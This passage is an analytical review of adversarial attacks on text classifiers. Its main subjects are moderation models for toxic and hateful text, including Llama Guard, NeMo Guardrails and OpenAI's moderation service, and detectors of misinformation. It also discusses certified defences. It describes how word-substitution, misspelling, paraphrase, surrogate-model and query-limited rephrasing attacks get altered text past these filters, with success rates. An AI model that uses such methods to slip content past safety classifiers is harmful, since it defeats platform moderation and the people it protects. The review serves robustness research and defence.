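*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used interval bounds to cover every combination of allowed synonyms at once. For each position in the text, the method takes the smallest and largest value of each embedding coordinate among the allowed words. It then calculates the range of values that each later layer could produce. If the correct class has the higher logit even in the worst case, the verdict is certified, meaning that no combination of allowed swaps can change it.

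Suppose "dull" is at (1.0, 0.2) in a two-dimensional embedding, and its allowed substitutes are "flat" at (0.8, −0.4) and "tame" at (1.4, 0.3). The first coordinate, a, then lies between 0.8 and 1.4, and the second, b, between −0.4 and 0.3. Suppose also that the negative class's score exceeds the positive class's by 2a − b − 0.5. Within these ranges, this lead is smallest when a is lowest and b is highest, which gives 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8. Because the lead stays above zero, no allowed swap can change the predicted class.

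The bound is lower than any real word's lead because no word is at (0.8, 0.3). The smallest real lead is 1.3, for "dull" itself. If the formula ended in −1.4 instead of −0.5, the real leads would be 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1, so the model would still classify every version of the review as negative, but the bound would be −0.1 and the proof would fail. The gap between the bound and the smallest real lead usually grows from layer to layer. Developers therefore have to train the model to keep its bounds tight, which tends to reduce ordinary accuracy and is difficult with large models.

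Randomised smoothing treats the classifier as a black box and takes a vote over its labels for many random versions of the text. One variant keeps a few words in each version and masks the rest. The nine-word review "a slow and clumsy film with a dull script" has 84 versions that keep exactly three words. If the classifier labels 74 of them negative and 10 positive, the review is labelled negative.

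An attacker who replaces one word can affect only the 28 versions that keep that word. Even if all 28 switched from negative to positive, 46 of the 84 votes would remain negative, so the majority verdict is certified against any one-word replacement. Replacing two words could affect 49 versions and leave only 25 negative votes, so the certificate does not cover two-word replacements.

Longer texts have too many versions to count, so the defender samples some of them and calculates a lower confidence bound on the winning share, as Chai and colleagues describe. The guarantee then holds with high probability rather than certainty. The certificate in the example also covers replacements that reverse the meaning. If someone changes "dull" to "brilliant", the smoothed model must still classify the review as negative, even if the review is now positive.

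*SAFER* (2020) partly avoids this problem by replacing words with random synonyms instead of masking them. Its certificate covers only swaps within its synonym lists, and an attack can use words outside them. In Gupta and colleagues' tests on the Stanford film reviews, SAFER raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks from 4.8% to 8.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by three points. On the MR reviews, it lowered the share of failed attacks from 10.7% to 3.7%, making the model easier to fool.

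Neither kind of certificate covers free paraphrase. Interval bounds need a list of allowed words for each position, but a paraphrase can change the order and number of words. Smoothing needs the altered text to share many of its random versions with the original, and if an attacker replaces seven of the nine words in the review, the two texts have no three-word version in common. More fundamentally, a proof needs an exact definition of A(x), and nobody has a formal rule for identifying all the texts with the same meaning as the original.

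## How robust are moderation models for hateful and toxic text?

Researchers usually test attacks and defences on classifiers they trained themselves, but operators often buy or download ready-made moderation models. Two papers have measured how well such models handle altered text. *TaeBench*, from Amazon, altered toxic texts to fool its own small models and then tested four ready-made models on them. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attacked three hate-speech detectors directly. Some of the tested products have since changed, and a September 2026 replication repeated the direct attacks on newer versions.

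### A filtered set of altered texts

The Amazon team tried to get toxic text classified as benign using 25 attack recipes: 20 variants of ToxicTrap, plus A2T, DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS and TextFooler. It attacked two DistilBERT models trained on Jigsaw comments and a BERT model trained on tweets. The attacks produced 936,742 altered texts, many of them useless. For example, one attack changed a complaint about "incompetent idiots" running Seattle into a remark about "capable geeks".

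Automatic filters then removed duplicates and texts with bad grammar or unnatural wording. The last step kept a text only if two models both classified it as still toxic. These were Mistral 7B, a language model prompted with a question and five worked examples, and a RoBERTa model trained on human labels. Annotators judged a random sample of 200 texts from each stage.

| Stage | Texts left | Toxic, according to annotators | Natural, according to annotators |
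|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the attacks | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After removing duplicates | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| After the grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| After the naturalness check | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| After the toxicity check | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

More than two-thirds of the discarded texts were duplicates, and removing them hardly changed the quality of the rest. The toxicity check had a larger effect, but it was wasteful. If the annotators' percentages hold for the whole set, roughly three-quarters of the 137,000 texts it discarded were still toxic. The overall gains of about six points are also close to what chance could produce with samples of 200.

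The toxicity check keeps a text only if a language model and a RoBERTa model both recognise it as toxic. The set therefore tends to leave out the alterations most likely to fool moderation models of those kinds.

### Misses with and without the attack

The team submitted the filtered texts to four moderation models that had not been used to make them: Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service (version text-moderation-007), Meta's Llama Guard language model, and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit that relies on a separate language model, here OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

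*TaeBench* gives an attack success rate for each model, which is the share of all altered texts in the test set that the model classified as benign. Moderation models also miss some unaltered toxic texts, so the table shows this rate beside each model's misses on unaltered toxic texts from the same sources. The test set contained 38,539 altered Jigsaw comments and 15,989 altered tweets.

| Moderation model | Jigsaw, unaltered | Jigsaw, altered | Tweets, unaltered | Tweets, altered |
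|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI's service | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | not reported | 8.9% | not reported | 7.3% |

Llama Guard missed 43.8% of the comments before they were altered and 77.2% afterward. Some of the misses on unaltered comments may come from a difference in definitions, since a rude comment can be toxic by Jigsaw's labels and still be allowed under the policy that Llama Guard enforces. The increase of 33 points is therefore a better measure of the attack than the final miss rate. For Detoxify, the increase is 27 points on comments and 18 on tweets.

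OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer altered comments than unaltered ones, although the paper says misses increase. The two columns contain different texts, so this doesn't show that the alterations made abuse easier to detect. Every altered text began as one that a local model had correctly flagged, while the unaltered column covers all the toxic comments, including hard-to-recognise ones. Suppose the service misses 24% of all toxic comments but only 10% of those the local model flags. A miss rate of 22% after the attack would then be a rise of 12 percentage points. Comparing each altered text with its original would show whether the attack increased misses, and would probably make the attack look more effective against the other models too.

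NeMo Guardrails had the lowest miss rates by far, but it also flagged a lot of harmless text. The team also ran the same 25 attack recipes in reverse, altering harmless texts until a local model classified them as toxic. This was harder and produced far fewer usable examples. Of the 40,386 altered texts that reached the toxicity check, only 4,193 passed as harmless. Either the attacks had made most of the others abusive, or the alterations had caused the two checking models to misclassify them as well.

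The next table gives both error rates on the Jigsaw comments, with their average in the last column. There are 1,575 harmless texts.

| Moderation model | Toxic texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 36.2% | 81.3% | 58.7% |
| OpenAI's service | 21.7% | 33.4% | 27.5% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 3.5% | 40.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9% | 60.3% | 34.6% |

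Random guessing would average 50%. By this measure OpenAI's service did best, and much of NeMo's apparent robustness came from flagging a lot of text, including harmless text. In the tweet data, which had only 126 harmless texts, NeMo flagged about half of them and the other three flagged 2% or 3%. These rates may not hold for ordinary harmless text, because the attacks selected for wording that a classifier tends to flag as toxic.

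### Training on the altered texts

The team then added part of the set to the training data of a DistilBERT model. Its miss rate on the altered Jigsaw comments fell from 74.99% to 14.58%. Bespalov and colleagues reported a similar fall for adversarial training with ToxicTrap, but the results in the other columns below are less favorable. The F1 scores, again out of 100, are for ordinary comments.

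| DistilBERT's training data | Altered toxic texts missed | Altered harmless texts flagged | F1 on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw only | 75.0% | 56.4% | 81.4 |
| Plus unfiltered altered texts | 16.6% | 76.3% | 79.2 |
| Plus filtered altered texts | 14.6% | 75.1% | 80.4 |
| Plus filtered texts, toxic and harmless in balance | 16.3% | 53.0% | 82.0 |

Filtering hardly mattered for this purpose. The same number of unfiltered texts lowered the miss rate almost as much, and for Detoxify the unfiltered texts worked very slightly better. The annotators had judged 88.5% of the raw texts toxic, so there were few wrong labels to remove.

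Adding only toxic examples also made DistilBERT flag three-quarters of the altered harmless texts, up from 56%. The model had presumably learned that odd wording signals toxicity. Adding altered harmless texts in balanced numbers reversed this and increased missed toxic texts by less than two points. For Detoxify, the same balanced mixture cut false alarms from 23.0% to 4.0% with almost no change in misses.

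The test texts were new but seem to come from the same 25 attack recipes as the training texts, so the improvement is little evidence of robustness to other kinds of attack, although the paper describes it as robustness to unseen attacks. DistilBERT also started at a disadvantage, since many of the texts had been selected because they fooled another DistilBERT model trained on the same comments.

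### Hate speech written by language models

Shen and colleagues studied a different threat, in which someone uses a language model to write hate speech in bulk and then alters it to get past a detector. To find out how well detectors work on such text before it is altered, they first collected 7,838 texts about 34 groups of people from six language models and labelled 3,641 of them as hateful. Two members of the team labelled each text, and a third decided when they disagreed.

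They ran eight detectors on the collection. TweetHate is a RoBERTa model trained on tweets, and LFTW comes from the *Learning from the Worst* project. The scores are F1 out of 100, and the last column covers posts that people wrote on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 86.4 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 74.2 |
| OpenAI's service | 85.2 | 90.5 | 65.8 | 63.2 |
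| LFTW | 82.5 | 84.4 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| Perspective | 82.1 | 87.8 | 62.1 | 67.9 |
| HSBERT | 78.5 | 81.3 | 60.6 | 54.8 |
| Detoxify (original) | 78.2 | 78.2 | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 75.5 | 77.3 | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| Detoxify (unbiased) | 73.0 | 70.0 | 58.4 | 54.3 |

Every detector did worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's, and Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle to identify hate speech from newer language models. But their figures suggest that Perspective's score fell because it wrongly flagged harmless texts that contained swearing. Swearing appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and Perspective correctly passed only 46.3% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 81.5% of GPT-3.5's. Together with the F1 scores, these pass rates imply that Perspective still caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts.

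All eight detectors also scored lower on human-written posts than on the language models' texts overall. High detection rates on machine-written hate speech therefore poorly predict performance on ordinary posts, even without an attack.

### Direct attacks on three detectors

For the attacks, Shen and colleagues chose 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's service and TweetHate had all flagged. The attacker could see only each detector's scores. Four of the five attacks were DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS and TextFooler. In the fifth, a small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, paraphrased the whole text.

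Three members of the team also read 30 altered texts for each combination of attack and detector and judged whether each text was still hateful and still aimed at the same group. The first figure in each table cell is the attack success rate among texts the detector had flagged, and the second is the share of the texts they read that passed this check.

| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI's service | TweetHate |
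|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2%, 76.0% | 72.8%, 87.5% | 75.8%, 81.0% |
| TextBugger | 84.9%, 84.6% | 83.3%, 88.5% | 78.3%, 100% |
| PWWS | 93.3%, 71.4% | 90.3%, 83.3% | 88.3%, 76.9% |
| TextFooler | 96.6%, 73.3% | 97.4%, 92.6% | 97.5%, 85.7% |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 85.2%, 95.4% | 95.5%, 96.2% | 95.2%, 100% |
| Paraphrase | 82.4%, 34.8% | 93.9%, 44.4% | 83.3%, 39.1% |

TextFooler succeeded on 96.6% to 97.5% of the texts. Altered texts that failed the readers' check usually did so because the attack had changed the name of the group, which often strongly influences a detector's score. A text that insults nobody in particular is not hate speech, so a detector may be right to pass it.

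Shen and colleagues therefore ran a version of TextFooler that could not change those names. Its success rate was lower, but multiplying the two figures in each cell gives a higher rate of valid successes. That rate rises from 71% to 81% for Perspective, from 84% to 95% for TweetHate, and only from 90% to 92% for OpenAI's service. The unrestricted attack had stopped at invalid texts when valid ones were available. Paraphrasing fooled the detectors at least 82% of the time, but the same correction reduces its success rate to between 29% and 42%, because the paraphrases often lost the hatred or its target.

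These corrected rates are rough because each is based on at most 30 texts. The readers also applied a looser standard than Morris and colleagues or Hauser and colleagues did for film reviews. A text's meaning could change in other ways and the text would still pass, as long as it stayed hateful towards the same group. This standard is reasonable for a moderation model, because a platform would want to catch the altered text too.

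The attacks needed repeated feedback from the detectors. On average, TextFooler used 207 to 329 queries per text, while paraphrasing used 11 to 19.

### Repeating the experiment

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study about a year after its publication. They ran the attacks on the original 120 texts, on 120 new ones from the same collection, and on 120 from a larger collection that they built with nine language models. GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models produced no hate speech for the larger collection, so its hateful texts come from older or open models.

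On the original texts, the success rates against Perspective and TweetHate differed from the published ones by 1.3 percentage points on average and never by more than five. TextFooler's rates were identical. This was expected for TweetHate, a downloaded model that does not change. The result for Perspective is more informative because Shen and colleagues had reported their findings to Jigsaw, which acknowledged them, yet the service was no harder to fool when Becker and colleagues tested it.

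TextFooler took over five minutes per text, compared with 38 seconds in the original study, because Perspective's free tier allows only one request per second. The original team apparently had a higher limit. Limiting requests can slow this kind of attack without making the model more robust.

Becker and colleagues also found a flaw in how the original team chose its texts. A text qualified if OpenAI's service scored it above 0.055, but the attack counted as successful once the score was below 0.37. A text that started at 0.2 therefore needed no alteration. Six of the 120 texts already scored below 0.37, and Becker and colleagues think the mismatched thresholds made the attacks look more successful than they were.

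The six texts probably did not raise the published rates. All five main success rates for OpenAI's service match fractions of 114 (111 out of 114 is 97.4%, for example), so the attack software seems to have left the six out. But other texts may have started just above 0.37, and those would have been easy to push below it.

The 120 new texts, chosen with consistent thresholds, were harder to disguise. Averaged over six attacks, success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were 6.2 points lower than in the repeat on the original texts. (The paper's text attributes this figure to OpenAI's service and TweetHate, but it matches the tables for Perspective and TweetHate.) The threshold mismatch can't have caused this difference directly, because it applied only to OpenAI's service. But it may have led to milder texts being included that the other two detectors also flagged with less confidence.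 The difference could also be due to chance, since all six attacks used the same 120 texts and an unusual selection would affect them all.

OpenAI had meanwhile replaced the model behind its service, so Becker and colleagues attacked the new one, omni-moderation. The table compares the success rates.

| Attack | Old model, original texts | omni-moderation, original texts | omni-moderation, new texts |
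|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| TextBugger | 83.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 95.5% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 92.0% | 91.5% |

On the same texts, the average success rate fell by about four points. The 13-point fall for the restricted version of TextFooler matters most, because nearly all of its altered texts are still hateful. The unrestricted version succeeded slightly more often against the new model, but Becker and colleagues read ten of the resulting texts and found that three no longer passed the check for hatefulness and target. They suggest that the new model may have been right to let such texts through.

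Some of the improvement may come from the threshold instead of the model. Both studies used a threshold of 0.37, but two models can score the same text differently, so a threshold that suits one may be too strict or too lenient for the other. Even if the whole improvement comes from the model, it is small, and the restricted attack still got past omni-moderation more than 80% of the time.

### Attacks prepared on a copy

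Both teams also tried attacks that query the target only once per text. They trained BERT and RoBERTa surrogates to imitate each detector, ran TextFooler on the surrogates, and submitted the altered texts to the real detector. The table shows how often these texts fooled it. In the replication, OpenAI's model is omni-moderation.

| Target | Surrogate | Shen and colleagues | Becker and colleagues, same texts | Becker and colleagues, new texts | Becker and colleagues, new collection |
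|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | RoBERTa | 47.1% | 40.3% | 43.3% | 32.5% |
| Perspective | BERT | 37.8% | 42.0% | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI's service | RoBERTa | 32.7% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 40.2% |
| OpenAI's service | BERT | 25.4% | 22.1% | 24.6% | 32.1% |
| TweetHate | RoBERTa | 49.6% | 59.7% | 52.1% | 43.7% |
| TweetHate | BERT | 20.8% | 20.2% | 21.0% | 18.5% |

In the original study, attacks succeeded about 97% of the time with direct access to the target model, but only 21% to 50% of the time when they were developed on a surrogate. The surrogates agreed with their targets on 93% to 96% of unaltered texts, but models that agree on nearly all ordinary texts can still have different weaknesses, and attacks exploit those weaknesses.

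This is clearest for TweetHate. In all four tests, attacks prepared on a RoBERTa copy fooled it two to three times as often as attacks prepared on a BERT copy. TweetHate is a RoBERTa model, so the result fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer better between models with the same architecture and tokenisation.

Shen and colleagues calculate that using a surrogate copy of the target makes the attack 13 to 21 times faster. This counts only the time spent altering each text, not the time spent collecting thousands of the target's verdicts beforehand to build the surrogate. With verdicts on only 100 texts, the attack still succeeded 23% of the time against TweetHate, compared with 50% for the full set.

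The success rate might be lower for texts that were new to the surrogates. In the original study, the surrogates were trained on a random 80% of a set that contained all the hateful texts in the collection. Their training data therefore probably included the original versions of most of the 120 attacked texts, along with the target's classifications of them.

### Which of these services remain

Several of these results describe products that have been discontinued or soon will be. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026. It will close the service at the end of 2026 and will not help users migrate directly to another one. OpenAI lists text-moderation-007, the version the Amazon team tested, as deprecated, and access to it ended in October 2025. The figures for that model are now useful mainly as a baseline for its successor.

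That successor, omni-moderation, is still available, and OpenAI says it is free and accepts images as well as text. Becker and colleagues tested the September 2024 version, which OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes as more accurate than the previous model across forty languages. Their attacks used only English texts, so they don't show whether its robustness also improved in other languages. People can download Detoxify, TweetHate and Llama Guard, and existing copies will keep working, with the same weaknesses.

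Some operators are replacing specialised toxicity scorers with general language models. One reply to a question about Perspective on the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, recommended a feature that uses a language model to sort posts according to each community's own rules.

### Language models as moderators

A general language model is not necessarily more accurate than the detectors it replaces. Before using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to label their new collection, Becker and colleagues checked it against the human labels on the original one. It reached an F1 of 86.5, compared with 86.4 for TweetHate in the original study. It caught 91.8% of the hateful texts but also labelled about 18% of the harmless ones as hateful.

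Some of those errors may be disagreements about unclear texts. GPT-5-mini differed from the human labels most often on texts by OPT, an older Meta model, and the annotators had also disagreed with one another most about those texts. But it also differed from the labels on 16.7% of GPT-4's texts, on which the annotators had agreed almost perfectly. Its F1 varied by target group too, and was 75.4 for texts about Asian people and 95.9 for texts about Christians. Shen and colleagues had found a similar spread for Perspective, from 66.7 for texts about gay people to 93.3 for texts about Christians.

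That study did not test GPT-5-mini under attack, so the evidence for language models comes from other experiments, which seem to conflict. The Amazon team's altered texts raised Llama Guard's miss rate by 33 to 41 percentage points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that texts altered to fool BERT and RoBERTa almost never fooled Llama Guard 2, although their direct attack on it usually succeeded.

The type of alteration probably explains much of the difference. Furniturewala and Zubiaga's gradient attack picks tokens that disturb one model, and there is little reason for the same tokens to disturb another. The Amazon team used synonyms and misspellings, which can hide the familiar abusive word from any model. The two studies also used different versions of Llama Guard and different texts. Llama Guard 2 was not especially accurate even on unaltered text. It correctly classified 69.2% of a balanced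 sample of 500 ToxiGen statements, where guessing would give 50%.

Language models may have an advantage against disguised spelling. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that general language models tolerate heavy character-level noise, although it did not test them as moderators.

Moderation models do much worse when an attacker rewrites the whole text and learns from each failure. Jian and colleagues found that twelve rounds of rewriting had an average success rate of 91.2% against smaller open models, compared with 80.3% against the leading ones. Half of the smaller versions had extra training on real moderation data from platforms. An operator that runs a small model on its own computers to save money or keep users' posts private may therefore be choosing the less robust option.

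## How robust are detectors of misinformation?

A toxic comment is usually short, and one or two words often carry the abuse. A misleading news article may run to hundreds of words, none of them objectionable by itself, so an attacker has many more places to make a change but no obvious place to start. Small edits are also more likely to change the correct label. Swapping one insult for another leaves a comment abusive, but changing a date or a name in a false claim can make the claim true, in which case the model's prediction should change too.

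### BODEGA's tasks and score

Early studies of these detectors nearly all used different datasets, classifiers and attacks, which made their results hard to compare. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark called BODEGA to provide a common test. In each of its four tasks, a model classifies a text as credible or non-credible:

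- Hyperpartisan news: the text is a whole article, and the label depends on the political bias of the outlet that published it.
- Propaganda: the text is one sentence from a news article, and it counts as non-credible if it uses any of 14 techniques, such as flag-waving.
- Fact checking: the text is a claim together with passages from Wikipedia, and it counts as non-credible if the passages refute the claim.
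- Rumours: the text is a Twitter thread about a news event, and it counts as non-credible if the first post spreads a rumour.

Only fact checking directly tests whether a claim is true. A hyperpartisan article can be accurate, and some rumours turn out to be true. The model for hyperpartisan news is given no evidence, so it learns the writing style of biased outlets. Rewriting an article in a more neutral style therefore removes the signal the model depends on without changing the article's label, because articles are labelled by outlet.

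Most studies limit how much an attack may change a text and then measure the fall in accuracy. Przybyła and colleagues saw no clear way to set a limit that would suit every task, so BODEGA gives each altered text a score instead:

score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the model's verdict changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity is the BLEURT rating, from 0 to 1, averaged over sentences. Character similarity is 1 − d/L, where L is the length of the longer text and d is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.

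Suppose that replacing "rise of" with "surge in" changes a model's classification of "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent." The replacement takes six single-character edits, and the longer version has 70 characters, so the character similarity is 1 − 6/70, or 0.91. If BLEURT rates the pair at 0.80, the score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.73. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, counting failures as 0.

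An attack can score highly without being valid. One of the best-scoring alterations in the fact-checking task, with a character similarity above 0.99, changed a single digit in the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is an American film from 1986. The accompanying evidence still gave 1986, so the altered claim was false and the model was right to reverse its verdict.

Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 best-scoring alterations in each of four tasks, all from BERT-Attack against their weakest model. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of those were rumours and five were fact-checking claims. Alterations to hyperpartisan articles were much less likely to cause this problem, because 13 of the 20 affected only minor sentences and the rest of the article still conveyed the message. Typical alterations probably preserve meaning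 less well than these, since the sample contains only the highest scores.

### Results by task and model

The benchmark's target models are a bidirectional LSTM, BERT, and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, a language model that Google released in 2024. Przybyła and colleagues trained each model for each task and attacked it with eight methods, which had access to its scores and no limit on queries.

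In the untargeted test, any change in the model's classification counts as a success, even if it corrects a mistake. The targeted test uses only non-credible texts that the model had correctly flagged, which is closer to what someone spreading misinformation would face. The table gives targeted success rates first for BERT-Attack, which substitutes words, and then for DeepWordBug, which misspells them.

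| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 96%, 47% | 95%, 20% | 95%, 34% | 55%, 5% |
| Propaganda | 94%, 72% | 79%, 64% | 85%, 38% | 78%, 29% |
| Fact checking | 85%, 64% | 62%, 27% | 76%, 8% | 80%, 3% |
| Rumours | 95%, 91% | 69%, 56% | 93%, 35% | 100%, 31% |

Rumour detection, which Przybyła and colleagues describe as the hardest task to attack, was hardest only in the untargeted test, where BERT-Attack changed 62% of verdicts on average. Making a detected rumour pass as credible was much easier and succeeded 69% to 100% of the time. Fewer than a third of the texts in this task are rumours, so the models may lean towards the "credible" verdict and be easier to push in that direction. In fact checking, where the classes are about equal in size, making a detected false claim pass as credible was harder than changing verdicts in general. BERT-Attack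 changed 77% of BERT's verdicts overall but only 62% of those on false claims that BERT had detected.

The attacks could also alter every part of the input, including the Wikipedia evidence and other users' replies in a Twitter thread. Przybyła and colleagues defend this by pointing out that people vandalise Wikipedia and can reply anonymously. But someone spreading a false claim usually controls only the claim, so the fact-checking results probably overstate what that person could do.

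### Are larger models easier to fool?

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that modern language models are often more vulnerable than smaller classifiers, and that attacks on Gemma can be up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. The 27% is a relative difference in BODEGA scores from the targeted fact-checking test, which had the widest gap in that direction. The best attack there scored 0.52 against the larger Gemma and 0.41 against BERT. On hyperpartisan news, the larger Gemma was less vulnerable than BERT, with a best attack score of 0.31, 46% lower than the 0.57 against BERT.

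The result also depends on the attack. In the same fact-checking test, five of the eight attacks succeeded less often against the larger Gemma than against BERT, including TextFooler (40% compared with 49%) and PWWS (37% compared with 47%). Misspellings worked less well against the larger Gemma than against BERT in all four tasks. Rumour detection gives better evidence that larger models are weaker, because seven of the eight attacks succeeded more often against the larger Gemma. So a larger model doesn't reliably protect against attacks, as Howe and colleagues also found, but these results don't show that larger models are weaker in general.

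### A contest with two rankings

An earlier fact-checking contest, FEVER 2.0, asked participants to write difficult claims from scratch, and the three valid entries mostly exploited known weaknesses such as arithmetic and reasoning about time. The CheckThat! Lab's 2024 contest, described in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024), instead asked teams to alter existing texts. The organisers added a fifth task, on tweets about COVID-19, to the four in BODEGA. Six teams attacked an LSTM, BERT and an adversarially trained RoBERTa, which the organisers revealed only a week before the deadline.

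The official ranking used the average BODEGA score over all tasks and models. Annotators also read 100 successful alterations per team from the fact-checking attacks on RoBERTa and judged whether each preserved the original text's meaning. The last column is the product of the two before it, and estimates the share of all fact-checking texts for which the team fooled the classifier while preserving the meaning.

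| Team | Main method | Average BODEGA score | Verdicts changed (fact checking, RoBERTa) | Meaning kept | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Several word-substitution attacks in turn | 0.75 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Substitutes chosen by a language model, with beam search | 0.71 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Split words and look-alike characters | 0.49 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
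| Palöri | Substitutes chosen by a language model | 0.48 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters or substitute words | 0.38 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.35 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The human ranking almost reverses the official one, with a rank correlation of −0.89. The two leading teams changed every verdict, but often by changing the facts, such as the time or place of an event. Ranking the teams only by how well they preserved meaning would also be misleading, because SINAI's entry changed the model's verdict only half the time. MMU_NLP and TurQUaz did best on the estimate of valid successes.

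Fact checking is the least favourable task for word substitution, so the gap might be smaller on other tasks. The annotators also agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judges assessed meaning, not whether readers would trust a post with oddly shaped letters. A platform could probably undo many look-alike substitutions by converting the characters back to ordinary letters before classification.

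Adversarial training helped in some tasks. On propaganda, BERT-Attack changed 70% of BERT's predictions but only 32% of the adversarially trained RoBERTa's, and TurQUaz's rate fell from 68% to 26%. The first result is unsurprising because the organisers had used BERT-Attack to generate the training examples, and some of the difference between the models may come from RoBERTa itself. TextTrojaners' rate fell only from 99% to 97%, although its attack needed 10,287 queries per sentence instead of 4,097. In fact checking, BERT-Attack changed slightly more of RoBERTa's predictions (79%) than BERT's (77%).

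### Why the number of queries matters

Someone trying to post a rumour can't submit thousands of drafts. In the contest, TextTrojaners' attack on RoBERTa averaged 15,458 queries per Twitter thread. If each query were a post, altering one thread at 50 posts a day would take about ten months, and few people would still care about the rumour by then.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* cites estimates that platforms allow 10 to 100 posts a day. Platforms do not disclose their limits, and the estimates come from help pages of companies that offer tools for scheduling posts, so they are only a rough guide. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which uses language models to attack four misinformation detectors, notes that commercial services limit the rate of requests and charge for each one. Limiting queries makes a test more realistic for an attacker with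 a single account on a platform, but it matters less if the attacker controls many accounts or can run a copy of the detector.

### Rephrasing in small steps

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, which appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, presents TREPAT, an attack that usually works within 50 queries or not at all. A language model suggests the changes, so the attack doesn't need to spend queries on ranking the words. It works as follows:

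1. Split the text into sentences or shorter phrases, because small language models tend to omit things when they rephrase long passages.
2. Ask a language model for several rephrasings of each fragment.
3. Compare each rephrasing with the original and separate the differences into small edits. Discard those that only add or delete words or that change too much of the text.
4. Apply one edit at a time and submit the result to the target model. Keep the five versions that lower the score for the original class most, and add further edits to those.
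5. Stop when the verdict changes. If the edits run out first, ask for new rephrasings of the best version so far.

A language model rewrote the sentence about food prices as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." The rewrite makes three edits: "surge in" for "rise of", "has caused" for "is resulting in", and "unease" for "discontent". Applied alone or together, these edits give seven altered versions, and one with a single edit may be enough to fool the target. A long article might have 30 possible edits, which give about a billion combinations, so TREPAT uses beam search and builds only on the best few.

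The choice of language model made little difference. In preliminary tests with six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, the smallest had the best score on two of the four tasks. Asking a model to change the style of a text worked better than asking it for a plain paraphrase. An informal style worked best on news and encyclopaedia text, and a formal one on tweets.

The table gives the share of all texts on which each attack changed BERT's classification. The "whole rephrasings" version of TREPAT submits the language model's text without separating the edits. The figures without a limit come from BODEGA's untargeted test.

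| Task (average words) | BERT-Attack, no limit | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | BERT-Attack in random word order, 50 queries | TREPAT, whole rephrasings, 50 queries | TREPAT, small edits, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (24) | 70% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| Fact checking (41) | 77% | 30.9% | 16.8% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumours (320) | 44% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Hyperpartisan news (709) | 96% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

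Without a query limit, hyperpartisan news was the easiest task for BERT-Attack. With a limit of 50 queries, the attack never succeeded, because ranking the words of a long article uses up the queries before the attack can try any substitutions. Trying words in random order skips the ranking, and it succeeded on 11% of the articles. Limiting submissions can therefore protect a detector better than many changes to the detector itself, at least against attacks that weren't designed to work under a limit.

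The version of TREPAT that uses whole rephrasings changed more verdicts than the version that makes small edits, but it also altered the text more. Its average semantic similarity on propaganda was 0.54, compared with 0.71 for small edits. At least one version matched or beat the BODEGA scores of all the earlier attacks in 15 of 16 combinations of task and target model. In tests with other query limits, both versions clearly led from 10 to 100 queries, but BeamAttack, which TextTrojaners had used in the contest, gained an advantage at 250.

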